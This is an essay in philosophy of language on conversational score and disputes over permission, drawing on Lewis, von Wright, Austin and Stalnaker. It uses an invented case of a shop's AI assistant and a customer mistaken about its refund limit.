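# Conversational Score and Disagreement About What Has Been Authorized

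## How speech changes what someone is allowed to do

A remark can change what someone is allowed to do. A landlord who tells a tenant "you may keep a dog" normally changes what the tenant may do in the flat, while a neighbour who passes the news on only describes the permission. Philosophers of language treat the landlord's remark as a change in the *conversational score*, a term that David Lewis introduced by analogy with baseball. The idea is simple when everyone agrees on the score, but it gets harder when two people leave a conversation with different ideas of who may do what, and one acts on a permission that the other denies having given.

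The score of a conversation at a given moment consists of what the participants take for granted, what they may and may not do, and whatever else later remarks depend on. It changes as people speak. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, included the boundary between permissible and impermissible conduct in the score.

A *scoreboard* is one participant's record of the score. Two people's scoreboards can differ without either person noticing.

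### Giving permission and reporting it

Suppose a householder answers a visitor's question with "You may park your car in front of my house." The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used this sentence in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), to show that the same words can either give permission or report what the rules permit. When the householder is giving the visitor permission to park, von Wright held, the sentence is neither true nor false, any more than "Open the door" is. When the householder is telling the visitor about the local parking regulations, the sentence is true if some regulation lets the visitor park there, and false if none does.

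The grammar of a sentence does not show whether the speaker is giving an order or permission or reporting one that already exists, and von Wright admitted that a listener cannot always tell immediately. A speaker can also do both at once, as when a sergeant reminds a soldier of an order and, in doing so, issues it again.

Lewis largely accepted von Wright's distinction but disagreed with him about truth. His *A problem about permission* (1975) describes a game with three players, the Master, the Slave and the Kibitzer (an onlooker). When the Master tells the Slave that the Slave may do no work tomorrow, he grants a holiday. When he says the same thing to the Kibitzer, perhaps to suggest that the Slave's life is not so bad, he only passes on information. Lewis gave the sentence the same truth conditions on both occasions. When the Master speaks to the Slave, the range of permissible conduct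 shifts so that the sentence comes out true. Everyone else has to choose a sentence that is already true. The logician Risto Hilpinen takes a similar view, on which a suitable act of permitting makes the sentence true, while the truth of a description depends on the norms it refers to.

All three agree that a report of a permission can be mistaken, which matters more here than whether a grant of permission has a truth value. A neighbour who wrongly announces that the landlord allows dogs has not allowed them by saying so, at least not without something more, such as the landlord hearing of it and not objecting.

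### Why the speaker needs standing

The neighbour cannot allow dogs, even if she tries, because she lacks *standing*, the position that entitles a speaker to permit, forbid or refuse something. In the classic discussion, *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin imagined walking up to a ship about to be launched, smashing the bottle against it and proclaiming "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*", though he was not the person chosen to name it. He thought everyone could agree that the ship would not have that name.

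Austin explained the failure by listing conditions that such an act must meet. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these conditions isn't met, the act *misfires* and is void. Insincerity is a different fault, which Austin called an abuse, and the act still takes effect. On his account, a manager who says "go ahead" while privately planning to complain later has still given permission.

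Austin classed permitting and authorizing as "exercitives", utterances in which a speaker exercises powers, rights or influence. He also noticed that they commit the speaker, and wondered whether permissions belonged with promises instead. Von Wright was drawn to the similar idea that permitting something is promising not to interfere with it. This partly explains why standing matters. A shop that permits its clerk to give a discount gives up its own complaint about the discount, while a passer-by who "permits" it has no such complaint to give up.

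The source of standing is less settled. In another of Austin's well-known examples, a castaway on a desert island says "Go and pick up wood" and gets the reply "I don't take orders from you". Austin observed that a ship's captain has an authority that the castaway lacks. The philosopher Rae Langton thinks the castaway can acquire it. In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015), she argues that a speaker who acts as if she had authority gains it when the others go along with her. For example, one member of an undecided group starts choosing the restaurant and ordering the cabs, and becomes its leader because the others go along.

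In *Norms and Existence*, the chapter of *Norm and Action* that follows the parking example, von Wright gave a harsher account of commands. Commanding normally rests on superior strength, meaning the power to punish disobedience, but he allowed that a person without that strength can occasionally command someone who mistakenly believes they have it. He did not extend the point to permissions, though someone who relies on permission from a person without standing to give it would want to.

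### Weak and strong permission

Two people can know the same facts, accept the same authority, and still disagree about whether an act is permitted, because they mean different things by "permitted". Von Wright distinguished two meanings in *The Analysis of Norms*, an earlier chapter of the same book. An act is *weakly* permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. It is *strongly* permitted if the authority has also considered the act and decided to allow it. The authority need not be aware of every strong permission, since some follow logically from other rules it has made. Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but many acts are weakly permitted only because nobody has ever thought about them.

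Von Wright drew the distinction because of that last fact. Nobody can list all possible acts in advance. New ones appear as skills and institutions change, and an authority may consider them late or never. Saying that the authority has allowed acts it hasn't considered would credit it with decisions it never made.

Suppose a library has no rule about sketching. One reader says sketching is allowed because no rule forbids it, and another says it isn't because no librarian has ever allowed it. They agree about the library's rules and everything that has happened there, but they use "allowed" in different senses. Once each explains which sense she means, they have nothing left to argue about, except perhaps whether to ask a librarian.

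An institution can close such gaps with a general rule, such as that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. This is one way to read the legal maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". Von Wright insisted that this rule is itself a very broad permission, which a given body of rules may or may not include, and not just a definition of "permitted". The reverse rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, creates a logical problem if it covers omissions as well as acts, because it would forbid both doing a thing and leaving it undone where the rules permit neither. The rule is consistent if it is restricted to acts, and an employer who tells staff to pay out only what the firm has approved is using this restricted form.

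Logicians still work with the distinction. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, analyse both notions within a family of formal systems for reasoning about rules. *Obligation, free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* points out that "strong permission" also has a second technical sense, unrelated to whether anyone expressly gave the permission. Von Wright's sense is the one that matters for what follows.

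### The refund case

In an invented example, a shop uses an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop is the *operator*, the business or developer that sets up an AI system for some purpose. The customer is the *user*, the person who talks to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses these terms, while OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses the terms "developers" and "users".

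The shop's written instructions to the assistant, which customers cannot see, allow refunds up to $50. A customer has read a stranger's claim on a forum that the limit is $200. She writes to the assistant, "You're allowed to do this, so please refund my $120."

| Whose scoreboard | What it contains | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's | The assistant may refund up to $50 | The shop's own instructions |
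| The assistant's | It may refund up to $50; the customer wants $120 and says this is allowed | The instructions and the customer's message |
| The customer's | The assistant may refund up to $200, so $120 is within the limit | The stranger's forum post |

What each party does not know matters as much as what it knows. The customer does not know about the $50 figure. The shop wrote its instructions before the chat and does not know about her request while the chat is going on. The assistant has both figures, $50 and $120, but does not know about the forum post because the customer did not mention it. It cannot tell from her message alone whether she is guessing, lying, or repeating something that someone at the shop once told her. She is in fact sincere but wrong about the instructions.

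Her first five words have the form of a report, but they are false as a report of what the instructions allow. If they are an attempt to give permission herself, they misfire, because she has no standing to decide how the shop spends its money. She is really relying on an authority that she believes the shop has already exercised. Langton calls this "outsourcing" authority, as when a parent says "The Bible says, don't steal!" instead of "Don't steal!" The customer, however, has the wrong source, because her confidence comes from a stranger on a forum.

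The case assumes the ordinary reading of the instructions, on which the shop has ruled out any refund above $50. It is hard to argue that the $120 refund had weak permission just because the instructions don't mention that amount, since a $50 limit would be pointless if the assistant were equally free to pay $51. If the shop had given no instructions about amounts, the disagreement could have been like the library one, with the customer arguing that nobody had forbidden the refund and the shop replying that nobody had approved it.

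She also draws the conclusion after her "so" rather quickly. Von Wright distinguished a bare *toleration*, in which the authority undertakes not to interfere, from a *right*, which also forbids others to hinder the act, and from a *claim*, which obliges others to make it possible. An instruction that the assistant may issue a refund permits the assistant to act, but does not by itself give the customer a claim to the money. Consumer law or the shop's published terms might create such a claim, but the case leaves both aside.

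### Where scoreboards about permission differ

Disagreements over a permission usually turn on one of four questions, though they can involve several at once.

- Did anyone give it? A clerk takes the manager's nod as approval, but the manager was nodding at somebody else.
- How far does it reach? Parents lend their daughter the car for the weekend, and she drives it abroad.
- Did the giver have standing? A receptionist waves a visitor into a car park that belongs to the firm next door.
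- Does it still hold? A lodger goes on using the garage because he never opened the letter withdrawing his permission.

Disagreements about reach take the most forms. Von Wright divided a command or permission into parts, including its content, the conditions under which it applies, the people it addresses and the occasions it covers, and people can disagree about each. For example, the shop might have allowed the assistant but not the delivery drivers (people) to issue refunds of up to $50 (content) for goods that arrive broken (condition), until the end of the January sale (occasion).

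Even a careful listener cannot always tell what a speaker has permitted. In Lewis's game, the Master has ordered the Slave to carry rocks every day of the week and to leave the wine alone. On Thursday he permits the Slave to do no work on Friday. Presumably he has not also permitted the Slave to take Saturday off or to spend Friday in the wine cellar, though he mentioned neither. Lewis considered several principles for identifying which holidays had become permissible. One was to choose those most like what was permissible before, but this seemed to favour a Friday spent lifting weights in the gymnasium, because that is so much like carrying rocks. He doubted that any of the principles led to a simple and definite rule.

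It can also be hard to tell whether a permission was ever given, because saying the words is not enough. Von Wright pointed out that an actor who makes a promise on stage has promised nothing, and held that the same is true of the language of commands and permissions. He added that a permission exists only while it is in force. The fact that someone once gave it, which may be all the lodger remembers, does not keep it in force.

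The refund case can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on who describes it. The customer would see a disagreement about reach, since she and the shop agree that the assistant may issue refunds and differ only on the amount. The shop would say that nobody ever gave permission for more than $50, and that the stranger who wrote of $200 had no standing to give it. The case would fall under another heading if the limit had been $200 until last month and the stranger's forum post had been accurate when it was written. The customer would then send the same message, but she would be relying on a permission that the shop had given and since withdrawn.

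The $120 refund is permitted on the customer's scoreboard but not on the shop's, and the assistant has to decide how to handle the request. Whether the refund is in fact permitted could depend on the instructions the shop wrote, on something the shop, assistant and customer would all have to share, or on what one of them had reason to believe.

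## Lewis: one score for the whole conversation

If a conversation has a single score, the shop and the customer cannot both be right about the $120 refund. Lewis wrote as if each conversation had one score, and his comparison with baseball shows why that is a natural assumption.

At any point in a baseball game, the score in Lewis's broad sense is a list of seven numbers: each team's runs, the inning, the half of the inning, and the strikes, balls and outs. Some rules determine how the players' behaviour changes these numbers, and others determine what counts as correct play given the numbers. For example, what a batter may do after two strikes differs from what he may do after three. Lewis called both kinds of rules *constitutive*, because together they fix what "score" and "correct play" mean.

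In a conversation, as in baseball, the score affects which moves are acceptable, and the moves change the score. People can try to steer the score, sometimes in opposing directions, as when a debater tries to get an opponent to concede part of the case.

The comparison with baseball fails in one respect. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has made a mistake, and the count stays at three. In a conversation, when a remark would be unacceptable given the current score, the score tends to change so that the remark becomes acceptable. This adjustment is called *accommodation*.

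### The two rules

Lewis's rule for presupposition covers remarks that are acceptable only if the parties take some P for granted. If they do not already do so when someone makes such a remark, they start to at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. For example, a person who has never heard of Fred and is told "All Fred's children are asleep" will normally go along with the idea that Fred has children. That is why it would be odd for the speaker to add "and Fred has children". The main condition is that nobody objects. The parties need not believe P, since they may go along with it only for the sake of argument.

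Under the rule for permissibility between the Master and the Slave, the boundary of what is permissible shifts, if necessary, to make the Master's statement true. It moves outward when he permits something and inward when he forbids something. The rule applies only within the same vague limits, and only if some possible shift would make the statement true.

The first rule depends on how the listeners react, while the second depends on who is speaking to whom. Lewis did not make the Slave's silence a condition of the second rule, so a Slave who grumbles about an order is still bound by it.

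This works only if someone is already the Master. Lewis ensured that at the start by imagining two people "both willing that one of them should be under the control of the other". Their reason might be coercion, deference or a common purpose, and the control might cover only some matters. *A problem about permission* adds the assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are playing this game. It also sets aside the complications of a Slave with two Masters.

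Disagreement about standing therefore cannot arise in the example. This was reasonable for a paper about a pattern that permissions share with presuppositions, definite descriptions and much else, but it means the rule doesn't help two people who disagree about which of them is in charge. Lewis's general scheme for accommodation has room for standing in its clause requiring that "such-and-such further conditions hold", but he left others to specify those conditions.

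### Presupposing a permission and having one

The two rules give different results when someone without standing takes a permission for granted. Suppose the customer had written, "Please put my $120 through under your new $200 limit." She would be presupposing the limit instead of asserting it. If the assistant answered "Which card did you pay with?", the rule for presupposition would apply, since nobody had objected. The customer and the assistant would then take the $200 limit for granted in the conversation, and she could ask whether the remaining $80 would cover her postage.

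The boundary of the permissible would not have moved, because the shop had told the assistant nothing new. The score would then include both a presupposition that the assistant may refund $120 and a boundary that rules out the refund.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because one component concerns what the parties take for granted and the other what the assistant may do. Lewis described a similar conflict between two other components. In his example, two people plan a plutonium theft purely to show that the plant needs better security. Their plan includes the theft, but they take for granted throughout that it will never happen.

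A shared assumption can also be false. McKenna (2017), in *Conversational Kinematics*, discusses an example by Torfinn Huvenes and Andreas Stokke about identical twins, Castor and Pollux. Pollux was once expelled from school. Years later, everyone has mixed the twins up, including the twins themselves. Castor tells his friends, "I was expelled from school." Everyone present assumes the speaker is Pollux, but "I" still seems to refer to Castor, so what he says is false. McKenna uses the example against theories that let shared assumptions settle what counts as "knowing". It works at least as well against the idea that a customer and an assistant can raise a refund limit by both assuming that it has gone up.

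A presupposition can change what is permissible when the speaker has the authority to change it. If the Master says "Sweep the yard before your day off tomorrow" and has never granted a day off, we would naturally take him to have just granted one. The Kibitzer, who is only an onlooker, could not grant a day off by saying the same thing.

In the game, the Master cannot even misreport a permission to the Slave. In *A problem about permission*, the Master can remind a forgetful Slave of what is permissible without intending any change. But if the Master is the one who has forgotten, and he "reminds" the Slave of a holiday he never granted, the boundary of what is permissible shifts to make his sentence true, and the Slave gets the holiday. If he says the same thing to the Kibitzer, the boundary stays where it is and his sentence is false.

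Similarly, suppose a shop confuses its assistant's limit with another branch's and writes, "Remember that your limit is $200." Under the rule, this message raises the limit to $200. Many employers would call the message a mistake and expect staff to question it. The rule can allow for this only through its "other things being equal" clause, which Lewis did not spell out.

### Three definitions of the score

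It still isn't clear what determines the score. Lewis considered three definitions, which give different results when people's scoreboards disagree.

Under the *definition by rules*, the score is whatever the constitutive rules yield when applied to the history of the game. If there have been three outs, then the count is three even if both teams believe it is two. Likewise, if two people disagree about a permission, what the person in charge has said determines which of them is mistaken, or whether both are.

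In the game in *A problem about permission*, everything is permissible at the start, and after that only the Master's statements to the Slave change what is permissible. The Master can therefore be wrong about his own orders, and the Slave or the Kibitzer can remind him of them. The Kibitzer has no power to permit anything, but he may well have the most accurate scoreboard of the three. This is close to the view that the moves people actually make form a public record that doesn't change with what they now believe.

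Lewis accepted this definition for baseball but doubted that it would work for conversation. The rules of conversation are probably seriously incomplete, so many different scores could fit the same history.

On the *definition by scoreboards*, the score is whatever some scoreboard registers. For baseball, Lewis suggested that this could be the visible scoreboard, the head umpire's mental scoreboard, or the many scoreboards in many heads "to the extent that they agree". If the umpire's mental scoreboard defines the score, he cannot be wrong about it, though the players may blame him for how he arrived at it. If everyone's mental scoreboards define it, there is a score only where they agree.

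The last of these is unattractive for permissions. Suppose a manager tells a clerk on Monday that he may leave early on Friday, and by Wednesday she has forgotten. The permission has dropped out of the score because their scoreboards no longer agree. She has in effect withdrawn it by forgetting, and the clerk could likewise escape a prohibition by forgetting it. The authoritative-head version is little better, because if the head is the manager's, her forgetting still removes the permission, and the clerk can only complain about how it happened.

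Lewis had a different worry about mental scoreboards, which was that it is difficult to say which mental states make up a person's scoreboard without going in a circle. For example, if a scoreboard is a set of beliefs about the score, we must already know what the score is.

He therefore tentatively suggested a compromise that could be called the *definition by role*. The score is still whatever the mental scoreboards register, but a scoreboard is now whatever mental representation best fills the role of changing with the conversation's history as the rules require. The rules no longer have to be complete, and the score can occasionally change in a way that breaks them.

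Lewis did not explain how this definition applies when two people have different candidates in their heads. One could choose the candidate held by the person who has followed the history better. The person who misheard then loses the argument, much as under the definition by rules. One could instead treat everyone's heads together as one scoreboard, but that brings back the problem of what to do where they disagree.

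Suppose a secretary keeps almost perfect track of what the staff may do but has one permission wrong. If her record fills the role of the score better than anyone else's, her mistake becomes part of the score. That is tolerable for an assumption about whether Fred has children, but much less so for a permission that someone has relied on.

Lewis started with what he called a "well-run" conversation, in which such problems are presumably rare. The philosopher Robert Brandom later gave up the search for one correct score and described conversations in which each participant keeps score on all the others.

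### Which actions a permission covers

Two people can also end up with different scoreboards when both have heard and remembered everything. The Slave's Friday off raises this problem, because the Master's words did not make clear which kinds of holiday he was permitting.

*A problem about permission* states the effect of a command in terms of sets. Let P be the set of ways things could go that are permissible now, and let A be the set of ways things could go in which the Slave does what the Master's sentence describes. When the Master gives the command, the new permissible set is P ∩ A, the part of P that is also in A. This removes from P exactly those ways things could go in which the Slave disobeys the new order.

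Lewis thought he could say only that permission adds some part of A to P, and that this part includes at least one course of events still open to the Slave. The obvious counterpart for permission, P ∪ A, would add all of A, which is far too much because it includes any Friday that the Slave spends in the wine cellar.

The hard question is which part to add. Adding as little as possible would leave the Slave with a single permissible holiday, specified down to when he takes each breath. Another proposal adds whatever was closest to being permissible before. This requires a ranking of impermissible acts and rules for how each order changes the ranking. Lewis returned to this proposal in 1979 and still had no such rules.

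Another approach is to work out what a permission covers from the Master's purposes in having the work done. *A problem about permission* objects that if the Slave knows those purposes, he doesn't need orders, and if he doesn't know them, he can't work out what the permission covers. Lewis granted that the Slave might know just enough, but found it hard to believe that the game depends on such a delicate balance. He was probably too pessimistic, since most employees know roughly what their employer is trying to achieve and still need instructions about particular things.

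The remaining proposal is to keep a list of requirements and cross out any that conflict with the new permission. If the list has one entry for each day of rock-carrying, the Slave crosses out Friday. But the list could instead have one entry for all the week's mornings and another for all its afternoons. Both conflict with a free Friday, and crossing them out also frees Saturday.

The two lists permit the same things until the Master grants the holiday. Two people could therefore use different lists for months without disagreeing about any act, and then disagree about Saturday as soon as he speaks, though neither had made a mistake that the other could point to.

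An example that Lewis took from Thomas Cornides shows how little the history may settle. A parent gives a child two orders and later a permission:

- You may play only if you do your homework.
- You may watch television only if you play.
- You may watch television and not do your homework.

Whether the child may now watch television without playing or doing homework depends on which order the permission cancels. The child may if it cancels the second order, but must still play in order to watch television if it cancels the first. Lewis thought the answer might remain unclear even to someone who knew everything relevant about the family and its reasons for having rules.

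Philosophers have continued to look for a principle. Yablo, in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, discusses the question alongside statements about what may be the case. Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, offers a solution within the same picture, in which each contribution changes the state of the conversation. But if Lewis was right about the Cornides example, no principle can be both fully definite and clearly correct. Some disagreements about what a permission covers will then have no right answer to find in the history, so the sensible thing for the child to do is ask.

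### When speakers push the score in different directions

Lewis said little about what happens when people try to move the score in opposite directions. Keith DeRose examined this in detail for the word "know". He is a *contextualist*, meaning he thinks the amount of evidence a person needs to count as "knowing" something depends on the conversation.

Tuckwell (2021), in *Non-ideal Epistemic Contextualism*, uses a variation on one of DeRose's examples to explain the difficulty. Hannah remembers visiting her bank on a Saturday and says she knows it will be open this Saturday. Sarah says Hannah doesn't know this, because banks sometimes change their hours. Hannah thinks such a change is too unlikely to matter. If each woman's remark is judged only by her own standard, both are speaking the truth and they aren't really disagreeing, although they certainly seem to be.

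DeRose wanted to preserve the disagreement, so he proposed that both remarks are judged against a single score. He calls this a single "scoreboard", meaning something that gives the right score by definition. *Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023), a blog summary of his argument, points out that Lewis's mental scoreboards are different, since each belongs to one person and they may differ from one another.

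The summary describes three of the options DeRose considered. On a "binding arbitration" model, a third party decides which speaker has the more reasonable case. With an "exploding scoreboard", the conversation no longer has a correct score, and neither claim can be judged true or false. The third is the *gap view*, which Tuckwell sets out more fully. On this view, "Hannah knows that the bank is open" is true if her evidence meets the standards of everyone in the conversation, false if it meets nobody's, and neither true nor false if it meets only some people's. Some philosophers treat vague words like "bald" similarly, counting "Bob is bald" as true only if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line.

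Tuckwell thinks the gap view's weakness is that it gives every participant a say. In one of his examples, you are walking with a friend who says she knows that vaccines reduce the chance of getting polio, and you agree. You then meet Anne te Vaks, one of the people Tuckwell calls "scorekeeping trolls". She suspects that better diet and hygiene explain the fall in polio and demands that your friend rule this out first. On the gap view, "I know that vaccines reduce the chance of getting polio" stops being true as soon as Anne joins the conversation and becomes true again when she leaves.

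He then combines the gap view with the principle that people may act on something only if it is true to say that they know it. If you were on your way to vote on compulsory polio vaccination, Anne's presence would make it impermissible to rely on what you knew a minute earlier. Under this principle, a knowledge claim that lacks a truth value rules out acting just as a false one does.

A gap view of "may" would need something similar. It would count "The assistant may refund $120" as true if the refund were permissible on everyone's scoreboard, false if it were permissible on nobody's, and otherwise neither. Two people arguing about what Hannah knows can both withdraw their claims and change the subject, but the assistant will either issue the refund or not, even if everyone withdraws their claims about it. So the view needs a default for cases in the gap.

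Either default causes trouble if everyone's scoreboard counts. If the assistant should refrain when scoreboards disagree, any participant can block a refund by thinking it forbidden, so a troll in the queue could stop the shop from paying anyone. If it should go ahead, any participant can authorize a refund by thinking it permitted, so the customer could get the money just by being mistaken about the limit.

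The problem arises because DeRose wanted every speaker's standards to count. This has some appeal for "know", since no one person decides how much evidence the word requires. It has much less for "may", because the shop decides its own refunds and the customer doesn't. If only people with standing count, the gap view becomes more plausible, but a single Master has nobody to disagree with. The view would be more useful in the case Lewis set aside, where two Masters of equal rank give different instructions. If two co-owners set refund limits of $50 and $200, a $120 refund would fall into a real gap, and the assistant would need a default or someone to arbitrate.

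### The refund case under each definition

In the actual case, the customer is like the Kibitzer, except that she wants the money. The shop is the only Master, so nothing she writes can move the boundary of what is permitted.

If the score is defined by rules, the assistant is therefore not permitted to refund $120, and the customer is mistaken about the score. This assumes that the shop's instructions belong to the same conversation as her message, though the shop wrote them earlier and she has never seen them. If the conversation began with her first message, its history would contain no orders, and by the rules of Lewis's 1975 game everything would be permissible, including a refund of a million dollars. It makes more sense to count the instructions, but then the customer had no way of working out the score.

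The definition by scoreboards gives a different result if the score is what all the scoreboards agree on. The shop, the assistant and the customer all list refunds of up to $50 as permissible on their scoreboards, and none of them lists refunds above $200 as permissible. They disagree about amounts in between, including $120, so there is no score for those amounts. If the shop's scoreboard is authoritative, like the umpire's, the $120 refund is impermissible.

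On the definition by role, the shop's and the assistant's scoreboards fit the history better than the customer's, which rests on the forum post. The refund is again impermissible, provided that the scoreboard that fits better determines the score. The result would be the same if the limit had been $200 until last month, because her scoreboard would not have included the shop's latest change.

If all three participants count, the gap view makes "The assistant may refund $120" neither true nor false. The assistant then has to rely on a default, and there is a practical reason not to pay yet, because the shop can still send the customer $120 tomorrow but would find it much harder to get the money back from her.

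## Stalnaker: common ground and what happens when it is not shared

Lewis's definitions of the score caused problems when participants in a conversation had different ideas of it. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker started from the participants' ideas. In his theory, the background of a conversation is its *common ground*, which is what the participants treat as shared. If they do not all take the same things to be shared, the conversation has a *defective context*.

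Two people can have the same information without its being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately emails Barney the same message. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent one message to both of them, her visit would have been common ground between them. Permissions work the same way. If a manager tells two clerks separately that staff may leave early on Friday, both clerks have the same permission on their scoreboards, but each may still hide leaving early from the other because neither knows that the other has been told.

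### Acceptance and the layers of belief

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, built his definition on *acceptance*. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, which a person can do without believing it. For example, people presume that a defendant is innocent in order to be fair, or grant a point for the sake of argument. A proposition p is common ground in a group if

- everyone accepts p for the purposes of the conversation,
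- everyone believes that everyone accepts p,
- everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts p,

and so on without end. Acceptance is enough for p itself, but the layers above it consist of beliefs. Stalnaker's reason was that people can communicate while pretending that something is true, but not while merely pretending to share the information they need to understand each other. Even a liar has to believe that the listener has the information needed to understand the lie.

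A speaker *presupposes* what she believes to be common ground. Her presuppositions are the part of her scoreboard that she thinks everyone shares. She can be wrong, since common ground depends on the whole group and her presuppositions depend only on her. Stalnaker had given much the same rough definition in 1978, in a passage that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes.

Critics object to the endless layers because nobody seems to have infinitely many beliefs. Stalnaker called his model an idealization and added in *Context* (2014), in a passage quoted in Swanson's *Context and Community* (2016), that beliefs about other people's attitudes can be tacit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges appeals to implicit knowledge, since nobody would readily agree to having knowledge at the seventy-sixth layer. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stopped at three layers. Two or three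 are probably enough for most permissions. A clerk who leaves at three o'clock wants the manager to accept that he may, and perhaps also to realize that he has heard.

### Where permissions fit

"The assistant may refund $120" expresses a proposition, which may or may not be common ground, just like the proposition expressed by "It is raining". Stalnaker's account therefore covers reports of permission, but it is less clear what happens when somebody gives permission.

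On Stalnaker's account, an assertion is a proposal to add its content to the common ground. *May, Might, and If* compares this account with Lewis's game of commands and permissions. The two differ because listeners can turn down a proposal, but Lewis's Slave cannot cancel an order by refusing to accept it. If a manager's "You may take Friday off" were only an assertion, she would be proposing that she and the clerk treat his Friday as free, but she is the one who makes it free.

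The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about promises. Suppose Barney promises Betty to mow the lawn. If his promise only makes them stop considering possibilities in which the lawn goes unmown, it has the same effect as an assertion that he will mow it. Theorists have therefore added other things that speech can change. The linguist Paul Portner proposed a *to-do list*, to which a command adds an item. The encyclopedia calls such additions ad hoc because they make no essential use of common ground. *Imperatives in a dynamic pragmatics* instead proposes adding the publicly evident goals of the people talking, arranged by their plans and priorities.

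Permissions do not fit easily on a to-do list. According to *Force and Choice*, Portner has permissions add an item to the list, just as commands do. The paper argues against treating the two alike. An order to refund $50 to everyone who bought a faulty kettle gives the shop's assistant something to do. Permission to refund up to $50 gives it nothing to do until a customer asks, and even then it may refuse. A list containing both would have to mark which items are optional.

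Whatever structure theorists choose, people can have different ideas of what is in it. The shop may think the assistant's list allows $50 while the customer thinks it allows $200. Asking who accepts which propositions about the permission is therefore simpler than working with the lists.

### The refund case in three worlds

Stalnaker represents beliefs with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. A person believes a proposition if it is true in every world she considers possible. Let p be the proposition that the assistant may refund $120. Three worlds are enough for a simple model of the case.

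| World | Is the refund permitted? | Customer considers possible | Shop considers possible | Assistant considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | No | only w1 | only w2 | only w0 |
| w1 | Yes, and all accept this | only w1 | only w1 | only w1 |
| w2 | No, and all accept this | only w2 | only w2 | only w2 |

A proposition is common ground at w0 only if it is true in every world that can be reached from w0 in one or more steps. A step leads from world w to world v if somebody in w considers v possible. Each step after the first corresponds to another layer of belief about belief.

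From w0, the customer's beliefs lead to w1, the shop's lead to w2, and the assistant's lead back to w0. Nobody's beliefs lead out of w1 or w2, so the worlds reached are {w0, w1, w2}. Since p is true in w1 and false in the other two, neither p nor its denial is common ground.

To find what one person presupposes, take the first step with that person's beliefs and later steps with anyone's.

- The customer's presuppositions leave open only {w1}. She presupposes that the refund is permitted. Everyone in w1 presupposes this too, so she thinks that her view is shared.
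- The shop's presuppositions leave open only {w2}. It presupposes that the refund is not permitted, and likewise thinks that everyone agrees.
- The assistant's presuppositions leave open {w0, w1, w2}. It believes that the refund is not permitted, but it does not presuppose this, because it knows that the customer thinks otherwise.

The union of these three sets is again {w0, w1, w2}. This follows from Stalnaker's result that the possibilities the common ground leaves open are always the union of those each person's presuppositions leave open. People's presuppositions differ only over w0, and only the assistant considers w0 possible, so only the assistant can see the problem.

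People can lack common ground without realizing it, even though people who share a belief in Stalnaker's sense also share the belief that they share it. Stalnaker had earlier overlooked this. A condition in one of his older papers implied that speakers always believe that everyone presupposes the same things, which would have ruled out a participant like the assistant. He withdrew the condition in 2002.

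The model makes the assistant more certain than it is in the original case, where it cannot tell whether the customer is sincere. We can fix this by adding a fourth world in which she knows that the refund is not permitted and is bluffing. If the assistant cannot tell that world from w0, it still believes that the refund is not permitted, but it can no longer be sure that anyone is mistaken.

The customer and the assistant still have some common ground. In *Précis of Context*, Stalnaker (2016) distinguished information about the subject of a conversation from information about the conversation itself. The customer and the assistant disagree about the limit, but both can take for granted that she has asked for $120. It is probably also common ground that refunds of up to $50 are allowed. She accepts this only because she believes the limit is higher, but people can accept the same thing for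 different reasons.

In w0, p is false because the shop's instructions rule the refund out, whatever anyone believes, and not because p is missing from the common ground. Someone could add the principle that an act is permitted only if its permission is common ground, but Stalnaker did not propose this, and it would have odd results. If a customer had never heard that the assistant could give refunds, the assistant would for that reason not be permitted to refund her $30.

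### How presuppositions come back into line

People often change the common ground by showing what they presuppose. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister. Once she has spoken, it is common belief that Alice thinks it is common belief that she has a sister. Bob assumes that she knows whether she has one, so he believes it too. In Stalnaker's logic, it follows that her having a sister is now common belief. Ordinary changes of belief can therefore produce what Lewis called accommodation.

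The customer's message shows just as clearly that she takes the refund to be permitted. But the conclusion does not follow, because the assistant does not come to believe that the refund is permitted. Alice is in a good position to know about her sister, while a customer has no special knowledge of a shop's instructions. A message from the shop's manager would have been different, because she would probably know the limit and could also change it.

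When a hearer does not share a speaker's presupposition, he can correct it. If Alice asks about Bob's baby daughter, "How old is he?", Bob can tell her that the baby is a girl, or just answer "She is ten months old". He can also let the mistake pass. Suppose Alice says at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the man is drinking Perrier. Since the drink doesn't matter, Bob may accept for the moment that it is a martini, and they then presuppose the same thing again, though it is false.

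Sometimes the hearer cannot accept what the speaker takes for granted, even if he wants to. Suppose Alice waves towards several women and says "She is the senior senator from California". Bob can tell that she thinks it is obvious which woman she means, but he doesn't know which one, so he has nothing definite to accept. The assistant is partly in this position. "You're allowed to do this" shows that the customer believes in a permission, but not who told her about it or whether she thinks the limit is $120, $200 or something else.

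### Why Stalnaker expected mismatches to be temporary

Stalnaker argued in 1978, from four premises, that defective contexts tend to correct themselves. Andrew Peet quotes the argument at length in *Defective Contexts* before criticizing it.

1. Hearers interpret what a speaker says in terms of their own presuppositions.
2. If the presuppositions of speaker and hearer differ and neither notices, communication is therefore likely to fail.
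3. Communication is the point of the exercise, so everyone has a motive to keep their presuppositions the same.
4. People drop many clues about what they presuppose, so the participants can usually tell when their presuppositions differ.

Stalnaker concluded that a defective context is unstable, and that contexts are normally either nondefective or "close enough".

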